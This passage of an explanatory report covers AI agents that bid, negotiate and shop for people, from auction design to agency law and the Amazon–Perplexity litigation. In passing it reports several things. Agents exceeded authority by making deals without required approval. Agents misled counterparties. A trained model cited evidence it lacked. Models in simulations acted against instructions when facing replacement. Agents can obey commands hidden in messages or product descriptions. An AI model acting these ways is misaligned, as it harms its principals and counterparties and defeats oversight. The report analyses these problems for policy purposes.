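But a very late bid may not arrive in time. *Late and Multiple Bidding in Second Price Internet Auctions* (2001), by the same two economists, shows that sniping can still be an equilibrium. Suppose two bidders each value an item at $300, bidding starts at $100, and a last-second bid has a 10% chance of getting lost. If both bid $300 early, the winner pays $300 and gains nothing. If both wait, each has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of being the only one whose bid arrives, and so of gaining $200. Waiting is therefore worth $18 on average to each bidder, at the seller's expense. Neither can do better by bidding early, because the other would respond at once and drive the price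 up to $300.

### Comparing two closing rules

Amazon ran similar auctions at the time, but without eBay's fixed deadline. Any bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid, so a rival always had time to respond.

Roth and Ockenfels compared 480 auctions completed between October 1999 and January 2000, half on each site. The table shows how many received their last bid in the final five minutes. For Amazon, they counted back from when the auction would have closed without that bid.

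| Goods | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 40% | About 3% |
| Antiques | 59% | About 3% |

In the final minute, 89 of the 240 eBay auctions received a bid, compared with one of the 240 on Amazon. Procrastination can't explain the difference, since people would presumably procrastinate equally on both sites. More experienced bidders also bid later on eBay but, if anything, slightly earlier on Amazon. This suggests that people were adapting to the rules, which a single laboratory session might have missed.

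The economists also sent a questionnaire to 368 people who had bid in the last minute on eBay. Only a fifth replied, but 91% of those said they had planned to bid late, mostly to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. However, 86% of the respondents had at least once started a bid too late for it to arrive before the auction closed.

Some people used a second agent, a service called esnipe, to submit their maximum bid to eBay's bidding software a few seconds before an auction ended. About 4.5% of esnipe's late bids failed in September 2000. When esnipe was auctioned on eBay that December, the winning bid of $35,877.77 arrived 14 seconds before the close.

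Buyers and sellers chose which site to use, so eBay and Amazon may have attracted different kinds of people. In *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) avoided this problem by running both kinds of auction in a laboratory, and found that the closing rule alone was enough to produce the difference. The laboratory result would have been less convincing without the eBay data, because participants had to stay until the end of the experiment anyway and so lost nothing by bidding late.

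Both sites gave bidders a proxy that followed their instructions faithfully. A detail of the protocol, separate from the proxy, determined whether bidders were wise to give it their true limit early.

### Software that bids for advertisers

When someone uses a search engine, advertisers may compete in an auction for space beside the results. There are too many of these auctions for a person to bid in each one, so many advertisers use software called an auto-bidder. They set a budget, a limit on the average cost of each sale, or a target return, such as $4 of sales for every $1 of advertising. The software chooses bids to get as much value as possible within that constraint.

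A limit on the average advertising cost per sale doesn't fully describe what an advertiser wants. Suppose a shop makes $10 on each sale before advertising costs and sets the limit at $10. If the software can get one sale for $4 and another for $16, it will buy both because they average $10, even though the shop loses $6 on the second.

Parkes cited such advertising as a working example of the revelation principle. But Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023) proved in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* that an advertiser can sometimes gain by misreporting its budget or target, even if the platform uses a second-price auction for every search.

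In one example, two advertisers with budgets of $20 and $49 compete for four searches. Each advertiser's program sets its bids by multiplying the value of every search by a single number, chosen to win as much as the budget allows. The table shows one equilibrium when the first advertiser reports its true budget and another when it reports only $10.

| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
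|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to first advertiser | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Value to second advertiser | $1 | $20 | $25 | $100 |
| **First reports $20** | | | | |
| First program's bids (value × 0.7) | $1.47 | $28 | $21 | $14 |
| Second program's bids (value × 0.91) | $0.91 | $18.20 | $22.75 | $91 |
| **First reports $10** | | | | |
| First program's bids (value × 1) | $2.10 | $40 | $30 | $20 |
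| Second program's bids (value × 0.217) | $0.22 | $4.35 | $5.43 | $21.74 |

If the first advertiser reports honestly, it wins searches 1 and 2, which are worth $42.10 to it, and pays $19.11, the amount the second program bid for them. It can't afford search 3, which would cost another $22.75.

After the lie, it wins searches 1, 2 and 3, worth $72.10, for $10. The second program wins search 4 for $20. Adding search 3 would cost it $30 more, bringing its total to $50, which is $1 over its budget. It therefore has no reason to bid higher, and its low bids keep the other searches cheap.

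The programs could also have settled on the second set of bids if the first advertiser had reported its true budget of $20, since those bids would cost it only $10. But advertisers can't choose which equilibrium their programs reach. Reporting $10 rules out the first set of bids, because the program could no longer spend $19.11. The example therefore proves that reporting a true budget can leave an advertiser worse off, but not that understating it usually helps.

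The usual argument for honesty in a second-price auction relies on two assumptions that don't hold here. The first is that the rival's bid is fixed, but a new instruction to one program changes how the other bids, as it did with Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents. The second is that bidders care about the money they keep, but these advertisers want as much value as possible and don't care about unspent budget.

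Alimohammadi and colleagues proved similar results for first-price auctions and for limits on the average cost per sale. Being honest does become an advertiser's best strategy in first-price auctions if every program has to use a single multiplier, as in the example. But using a single multiplier is a poor way to bid when winners pay their own bids, so an advertiser might get around the rule by splitting one campaign into several with different limits.

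Advertisers have less reason to lie when they value the same searches, because they all then face intense competition. In the example, the two advertisers value searches very differently, with search 4 worth five times as much to one as to the other. For real markets, *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022) develops a way to approximate the equilibria numerically and identifies cases where misreporting would help. Neither result shows how often advertisers lie or how much they gain.

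### When the seller supplies the buyer's agent

The platform that sells the advertising often owns and runs the auto-bidder. The platform then knows the advertiser's budget, writes the auction rules and collects the money. The theory assumes that the auto-bidder bids as well as it can for the advertiser, but the platform has a reason to make it bid less carefully.

The example shows how hard this could be to detect. In the first equilibrium, the advertisers pay $19.11 and $35, so the platform earns $54.11. In the second, they pay $10 and $20, and it earns $30. If the first advertiser honestly reports $20, both sets of bids are equilibria, and both programs stay within budget. A platform that controlled both programs could steer them toward the first equilibrium, and an advertiser who inspected its own program's bids would find nothing wrong. The advertisers would also get less total value,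 $167.10 instead of $172.10.

An advertiser may protect itself by telling the platform less. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a result by Mehta and Perlroth that a profit-seeking advertiser that fears the platform will later change the auction rules may do better to give its auto-bidder only a target. Mehta and Perlroth work at Google, which sells advertising through such auctions. This doesn't affect whether their proofs are correct, but outsiders would need the platforms' bidding records to find out whether advertisers lose money in practice.

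An auto-bidder from an independent company would remove this conflict, but it would probably have less information about each search.

### A chatbot that negotiates with suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and negotiating many of the smaller contracts would cost more in staff time than it saved. In 2021 the company began testing a chatbot, made by Pactum, that negotiates such contracts with suppliers by text. The chatbot can trade one term for another, for example by offering a supplier more notice of termination in return for a discount.

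Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues described Walmart's first trial of a chatbot that negotiates with suppliers in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2022). The chatbot approached 89 suppliers of Walmart's Canadian business and reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and got more time to pay. It later extended the system to other countries, and told Bloomberg in 2023 that the agreement rate was then about 68% and the average saving 3%.

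These figures come from Walmart, and DeWitt was one of its executives. They include no comparison with similar suppliers that the company left alone, asked for a discount by email or assigned to a human buyer. Some suppliers might have given 1.5% to anyone who asked. Walmart could easily run a fair test by choosing at random which suppliers hear from the chatbot.

Walmart's savings rate also doesn't measure how much surplus a deal creates. On a $100,000 contract, a 1.5% discount costs the supplier $1,500. If the supplier gets a longer notice period that it values at $2,000, it is $500 better off. If it gets nothing it values and agrees only because it fears losing Walmart's business, the chatbot has merely moved $1,500 from the supplier to Walmart, though the savings rate is still 1.5%.

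### Personal agents on sale in 2026

Several companies now offer agents that shop for ordinary people. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Muse had more than 10 million accounts (Veiga 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

Fewer people use it regularly. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, a few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. Zuckerberg later said that about a quarter of the people who had set it up used it daily, as Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. He also said that, for more than a quarter of the active users who bought things through Muse, the average purchase was over $200. That is about ten times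 the average price in Anthropic's Project Deal.

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, work inside ChatGPT and can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts a user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they were at first available only to people paying $100 a month. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers and to users in Europe. Anthropic released a preview of a similar agent, Claude Duet, in October, which asks for the user's approval before buying anything.

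Dots became cheap enough for this wider release partly because OpenAI now sends many tasks to models that need less computing power than its best one. This could matter when an agent has to bargain, because people represented by a smaller model in Project Deal got worse prices and did not seem to notice. Project Deal is only a loose comparison, though, since today's cheaper models may well bargain better than the best model of a year ago. OpenAI measures Dots on tasks such as booking classes and ordering groceries, and an agent can complete these without getting a good price.

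Meta's business plan creates another possible conflict. Muse is to stay free for most users, and Meta intends to charge businesses a fee when it helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Suppose Muse can buy a tent for $95 from one shop or $110 from another. If both shops paid a 5% fee, Meta would earn $4.75 from the cheaper tent and $5.50 from the more expensive one. If the more expensive shop agreed to pay 10%, Meta would earn $11 from its tent. The user might never learn that the $95 tent was available.

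Usage figures don't show whether users get good deals. People keep using services for many reasons, such as saving time, and early users probably differ from other people. Meta or OpenAI could test this by randomly assigning shoppers to use an agent or shop by themselves, then publishing what each group bought, what they paid and whether they were satisfied.

### Retailers that admit agents and retailers that don't

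An agent can compare only the shops that allow it access. *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse 12 days after its launch. Amazon told the outlet that apps that buy for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. Amazon also promotes its own shopping agents, and in 2025 it sued another AI company, Perplexity, over the same issue.

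Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, suggests a commercial motive. Amazon can make money by showing human visitors ads and tempting them to buy more, which is harder if they send software instead. Both explanations could be true, since an undisclosed agent can cause real problems for a shop and also reduce its advertising income.

Walmart took the opposite approach in October 2026. Customers can give each agent its own profile in their Walmart account, which keeps the agent's purchases separate from their own. They can require the agent to ask before every order or let it spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. They can also delete the profile at any time. Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card (The Straits Times, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, 2026).

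Other retailers fall between these two. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) and its *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describe several of their policies.

| Retailer | Policy on outside agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them and offers its own |
| Walmart | Admits them with a spending limit or the customer's approval, and hides card details from them |
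| Home Depot | Plans to admit agents that identify themselves and their customer |
| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases |
| Tapestry, which owns Coach | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout |

Like the coded limits in Liu's tests, Walmart's spending limit works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or obeys a command hidden in a product description. But Walmart, the seller, also holds the buyer's mandate. This does little harm while everyone pays the listed price. If a shop bargained or set a different price for each customer, telling the shop that an agent may spend $200 would be unwise.

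Home Depot's identification rule makes it harder for one buyer to pose as several, but it also lets a shop treat people who use agents differently from people who visit in person.

Amazon's block matters because so many purchases end there. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website, so many people seem to use AI for research and then buy the item themselves. A loyal delegate that finds the best offer on Amazon would have to send its principal there even though it can't complete the purchase. If its maker earns a fee only on completed sales, the maker would lose that fee.

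### Bargaining hard without wronging the other side

Agents have little to negotiate in shops with fixed prices, but companies also want them to haggle over goods, settle disputes with customer service and ask for better salaries. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how an agent should negotiate. The Swedish article *AI ska förhandla din lön* ("AI will negotiate your salary") summarises the report (Colliander, 2026). Two people familiar with the talks said the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. Anthropic declined to comment, so the details rest on unnamed sources.

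One idea was to have the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Ana's document might include the limits she has already set and also forbid the agent to hide the slipping gears. It could also settle in advance how hard the agent should press Ben, since her instruction to get a good price doesn't specify that.

Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Asking about every offer saves the user little time, but an agent that never asks may misjudge what they would accept. The agent also needs enough suspicion to avoid obeying hidden commands in messages, but not so much that it walks away from honest sellers.

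Users may lose little when their agents show restraint. In Anthropic's book-trading trial, Project Swap, half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to see that everyone got a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Anthropic's cheapest model to its more powerful Opus raised the score by about six times as much. But both sides can easily gain from trading books, because people like different ones. When an agent negotiates a salary, every extra dollar for the employee comes from the employer, so consideration for the other side could cost its user much more.

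## What law requires of an agent and of those who deal with it

Suppose Ana asks her friend Sam, rather than software, to sell the bicycle. She gives him only a lowest price and a deadline, but the law adds duties that neither of them mentioned. It also determines whether Ana has to honour a sale that Sam should not have made. Better bargaining or market rules can't replace these legal rules, which determine who pays when something goes wrong.

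### The duties of a human agent

In the United States, most of these rules come from court decisions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises them in numbered sections, which courts often follow although they are not a statute. An agency relationship begins when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Sam would then owe Ana several duties:

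- Loyalty requires him to act for her benefit throughout the sale. He may not take a tip from Ben for favouring him, or secretly buy the bicycle himself.
- He may act only within the authority she gave him, and he must follow her lawful instructions.
- Confidentiality forbids him to use or reveal her private information, such as her $200 limit, for his own purposes or anyone else's.
- Candour requires him to tell her what she would need to know, such as that a second buyer has offered more.
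- Care requires reasonable competence, such as finding out what similar bicycles sell for.

If Sam breaches a duty, Ana can seek many kinds of remedies, according to *Agency Actions—Agent Personally Liable for Breach of Duty*, a chapter written for US lawyers. She can also release him from his duties of loyalty or confidentiality, but only if he first tells her the facts that would affect her decision. Her consent must concern a particular transaction or a type of transaction that she could expect.

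Sam's authority depends on what he reasonably believes Ana wants at the time he acts. If he discovers that the bicycle is a collector's item worth $2,000, he can't reasonably believe that she would still want to sell it for $250, even though that price is above her limit. The same test could help a software delegate decide when to stop and ask.

### Why software cannot owe these duties

Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent is a person who has consented to the role. A company can be an agent, but a program can't consent, be sued or pay damages. Some statutes call such programs "electronic agents", a label Kleinberger (2011) describes as "oxymoronic" from the standpoint of agency law.

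The duties therefore have to fall on a person or a company. Ana is one candidate, since she chose to use the delegate and benefits from the sale. Dalley explains in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law keeps people from escaping liability by acting through others, and the same reasoning applies to someone who acts through software.

But this covers only what Ana owes to Ben. Sam owed Ana loyalty, confidentiality and candour, and she can't owe these duties to herself. When she uses software instead, only the company that provides it could owe them to her, and it is uncertain whether providers already do. A company that offers to shop on someone's behalf looks more like an agent than one that sells a general-purpose program, but its terms of service may say that it doesn't act for the user.

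### Contracts that no person has read

The law on whether software can make a contract is more settled. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because a program helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound by the contract.

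The state act also lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose Ben types $3,000 instead of $300 into Ana's delegate, and the delegate gives him no chance to correct it. He can cancel if he tells Ana promptly, returns anything he received, and has not benefited from it. The rule covers only mistakes a person makes when dealing with a program, so it doesn't help Ana if her own delegate makes the mistake.

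The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the UN's trade-law commission adopted in July 2024, deals with that situation. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but the commission's earlier texts on electronic commerce have become law in more than a hundred jurisdictions, according to the UN Information Service (2024). The new text covers systems that behave unpredictably as well as those that follow fixed rules, so it applies to language-model agents.

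Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a program's actions. Without such an agreement, an action belongs to the person who uses the program for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Article 8, which is optional, makes an exception only when Ana could not reasonably have expected what her delegate did and Ben knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. In that case, Ben can't rely on the action.

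### When a delegate exceeds its mandate

Suppose Sam sells the bicycle for $150. He had no actual authority to accept that price, but Ana had told Ben that Sam was handling the sale. If Ben reasonably believed, because of what she said, that Sam could accept $150, then Sam had apparent authority and Ana has to honour the sale. She can then try to recover her loss from Sam.

The table applies Articles 7 and 8 to a software delegate. Bicycles like Ana's sell for about $250, and she has told the delegate to take at least $200 and to ask her before agreeing to instalments.

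| What the delegate does | Must Ana honour the deal? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sells for $150 | Probably | Ben could take the price for an ordinary bargain |
| Agrees to $250 in instalments without asking | Probably | Ben couldn't know that she wanted to approve this |
| Sells for $20 | Probably not | Ben should have realised that it was a mistake |
| Sells for $150 because Ben hid a command in a message | Probably not | Ben knew that she didn't expect it |

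Ben could dispute even the third answer. He might say that people sometimes sell things for almost nothing to clear a garage, or that Ana should have expected trouble because language models are known to exceed their authority. In Liu's tests, the worst model made deals or shared protected documents without the required approval in 23% of scenarios. As such evidence accumulates, users may find it harder to call these failures unexpected.

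It is also unclear what Ben "knew" if he too was using a delegate and first heard about the $20 price afterwards. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price because of a fault at an exchange. The judges looked at what the program's author had known and intended, and a majority held that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. That approach suits a program whose author chose the price in advance, but it fits a language-model agent less well, because nobody at the AI company decides what the agent will do when someone offers $20 for a bicycle.

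The delegate might also assure Ben that the gears are fine. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, Ana can't escape the legal consequences of breaking a rule merely because she used an automated system. If the law where she lives makes sellers liable for false descriptions, she will be liable for this one.

Where Ana bears a loss that Sam caused, she could recover it by claiming for breach of duty. If software caused the loss, she has to rely on her contract with the provider, which may well exclude such losses, and on whatever consumer law applies. The Model Law doesn't change the contract or consumer law.

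### Whether a website can refuse someone's agent

Ana and Ben were both willing to deal with software, but in its dispute with the AI company Perplexity, Amazon was not. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon.

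Amazon (2025) said in a letter of 31 October 2025 that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, but had later reversed that decision. Perplexity also declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

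Amazon compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it said respect a restaurant's choice to take part or not. Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", according to Customer Experience Dive. Perplexity compared its software to an assistant or employee acting for the user.

In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon while the case went on. She found strong evidence that it entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", according to Courthouse News. On this view, a customer's permission isn't enough to let an agent into their account if the shop objects.

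The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their conclusion that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person". On this reading, the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could criminalise ordinary people who use such tools.

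Perplexity had publicly defended the assistant as a kind of employee, but it won this stage of the case because the law doesn't treat the assistant as one. The result also depends on how Comet works. The same court had earlier held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might rule differently on an agent that contacted a shop directly from its maker's servers. Developers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a privacy reason, to run agents on users' own devices.

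The judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so the ruling does not give anyone a right to send an agent to a shop. An earlier case suggests how much such terms can matter. The company hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn, won an important appeal under the hacking law but was later found to have broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

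If the user is the one who enters the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, sees no easy answer. People could face serious legal risks if they had to check for permission before visiting every website. But operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic, and Goldman expects them to claim more than they need.

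Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider its position and lost again on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Ten days later, Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and told customers in a notice that they had agreed to conditions forbidding unauthorised agents. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

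On 21 September Amazon also filed a revised complaint against Perplexity. It relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That appears to be the latest reported step as of early December 2026. Perplexity is free of the original order, but no court has finally decided whether Amazon can use its terms to keep the assistant out. Meanwhile, Amazon can try to block agents by technical means, as it has done with Muse.

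### Proposals to make agents answer to users

Several legal scholars want providers to owe users something closer to what Sam owes Ana. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, describes how to build and audit a system that acts as a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty of loyalty and care. The designer first studies the setting, identifies the people the system serves and works out their interests. The system must then be loyal to those interests and pursue them with appropriate care. One reason for this approach is that users can't meaningfully consent in advance to everything a complicated system might do.

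Such a duty would affect how companies make money from agents. In the earlier example of two tents, Meta would earn more if Muse chose the more expensive one. A human agent could not accept a fee from the shop without the customer's informed consent. Under the Restatement, mentioning fees in the terms of service might not be enough, because the agent must also disclose facts that would reasonably affect the customer's judgment, which surely include the existence of the cheaper tent.

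Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar propose agents that work only for their users, which would address this conflict through the agents' design and ownership. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) more broadly uses agency law to identify problems such as hidden information, wide discretion and doubtful loyalty. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' actions visible, settle who is liable for those actions and bring a wider range of interests into the agents' design.

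### Objections to a duty of loyalty

The most obvious objection is cost. Suppose one purchase in a hundred goes wrong and costs the user $50. A provider that covered these losses would have to charge an extra 50 cents per purchase. Users already bear that loss on average, so shifting it need not make them worse off, and the provider is better placed to prevent the errors. Lawsuits would add further costs, though. If Ana's delegate sells the bicycle for $210, proving whether the delegate was disloyal, careless or unlucky may be very hard.

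Users may also have to pay for an agent that is independent of platforms. Muse is free to most users partly because Meta plans to charge sellers. An agent small enough to run on a user's own computer may bargain less well, as Anthropic's smallest model did in Project Deal, so users might have to choose between a more loyal agent and a more capable one.

One company may also supply the delegates on both sides, which creates another difficulty. If Ana and Ben use the same service, the provider holds both her $200 limit and his $300 limit. The Restatement lets an agent act for both sides of a transaction if it deals fairly with them, tells each that it also acts for the other, and discloses the facts that would affect their judgment. Read literally, this would require telling each user the other's limit, which the agent also has a duty to keep confidential. A provider could keep the two delegates'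 information separate and have both users agree in advance on what stays secret. But it would still need to show that neither delegate had favoured the customer who paid for a more expensive plan.

An agent's duty to its user also gives it little guidance on how to treat everyone else. An agent that invents competing offers may serve its principal very well. Pan and colleagues found that agents misled the other side more often when their principal was present. Benthall and Shekman's procedure begins with the interests of the system's principals, so other rules have to protect Ben from lies about the gears, and customers from paying more because two sellers' loyal pricing agents keep prices high.

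Researchers can already test some of these duties. Liu counts false claims made on the principal's behalf as a breach of candour, though his published results include no score for them. He also cites *LoyaltyEval*, a 2025 benchmark that turns the Restatement and related sources into rules and tests whether a language model can spot violations. Such tests could help a court or regulator decide what reasonable care requires of a provider, but they can't determine whom a delegate should favour when its duties conflict.

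### Whether rewards and penalties work on a model

Agency law relies partly on Sam not wanting to pay damages. Economists make a similar assumption in principal-agent theory, which studies how to get an agent to act in a principal's interest when the agent's information or effort is hidden. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that this theory fits language-model agents, and illustrates the theory with a worker in a goldmine.

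The owner can see how much gold the worker finds but not how hard he works. A good result is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good result from 1/3 to 2/3. If the worker's pay doesn't depend on the result, he doesn't work hard, and the mine earns $1,000 on average. A bonus of $100 for a good result is just enough to get him to work hard. The owner then earns $1,900 two times out of three and $500 otherwise, or about $1,433 on average.

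The theory of hidden information applies well to AI agents. An agent may have read documents its supervisor hasn't seen, its internal calculations are hard to interpret, and its account of its reasoning may be incomplete. Ana has much the same problem with a delegate that reports only the final price.

The bonus is harder to apply to a language model. The worker wants money and dislikes effort, but a model has no use for $100 and no obvious reason to avoid work. The paper argues that models can acquire goals of their own, and cites simulations in which models acted against their instructions when they faced replacement. Models with such goals may have something to gain or lose, but this is a poor basis for penalties, because the threat of replacement helped cause the bad behaviour in those simulations.

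Incentives do affect models in two other ways. One is through the interests of the person they represent. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, agents were honest far more often when honesty was best for the job seeker than when lying could help. Market rules can therefore influence a model that acts in its principal's interest, even if the model has no interests of its own. This supports using mechanism design between delegates, but doesn't show that a bonus would make a disloyal delegate loyal.

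The other is training, where a high score resembles performance pay and can go wrong in a similar way. Hua and colleagues' small model, scored only on the final terms of a deal, learned to cite evidence it didn't have. But training happens before the delegate meets Ben, and Ana usually has no control over it, so she can't use it to penalize the model for a bad sale.

Kolt uses principal-agent theory to describe the problem but doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act so quickly and are so hard to interpret. Those remedies still work on companies, which lose money when they pay damages and can change their products to avoid paying them. A provider that had to pay whenever a delegate sold below Ana's limit would have a simple solution, since Liu found that ordinary code could block nearly all unauthorised agreements. There is no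 equally simple way to keep a delegate from hinting at her limit in conversation, so a provider liable for such leaks might stop offering delegates that haggle.
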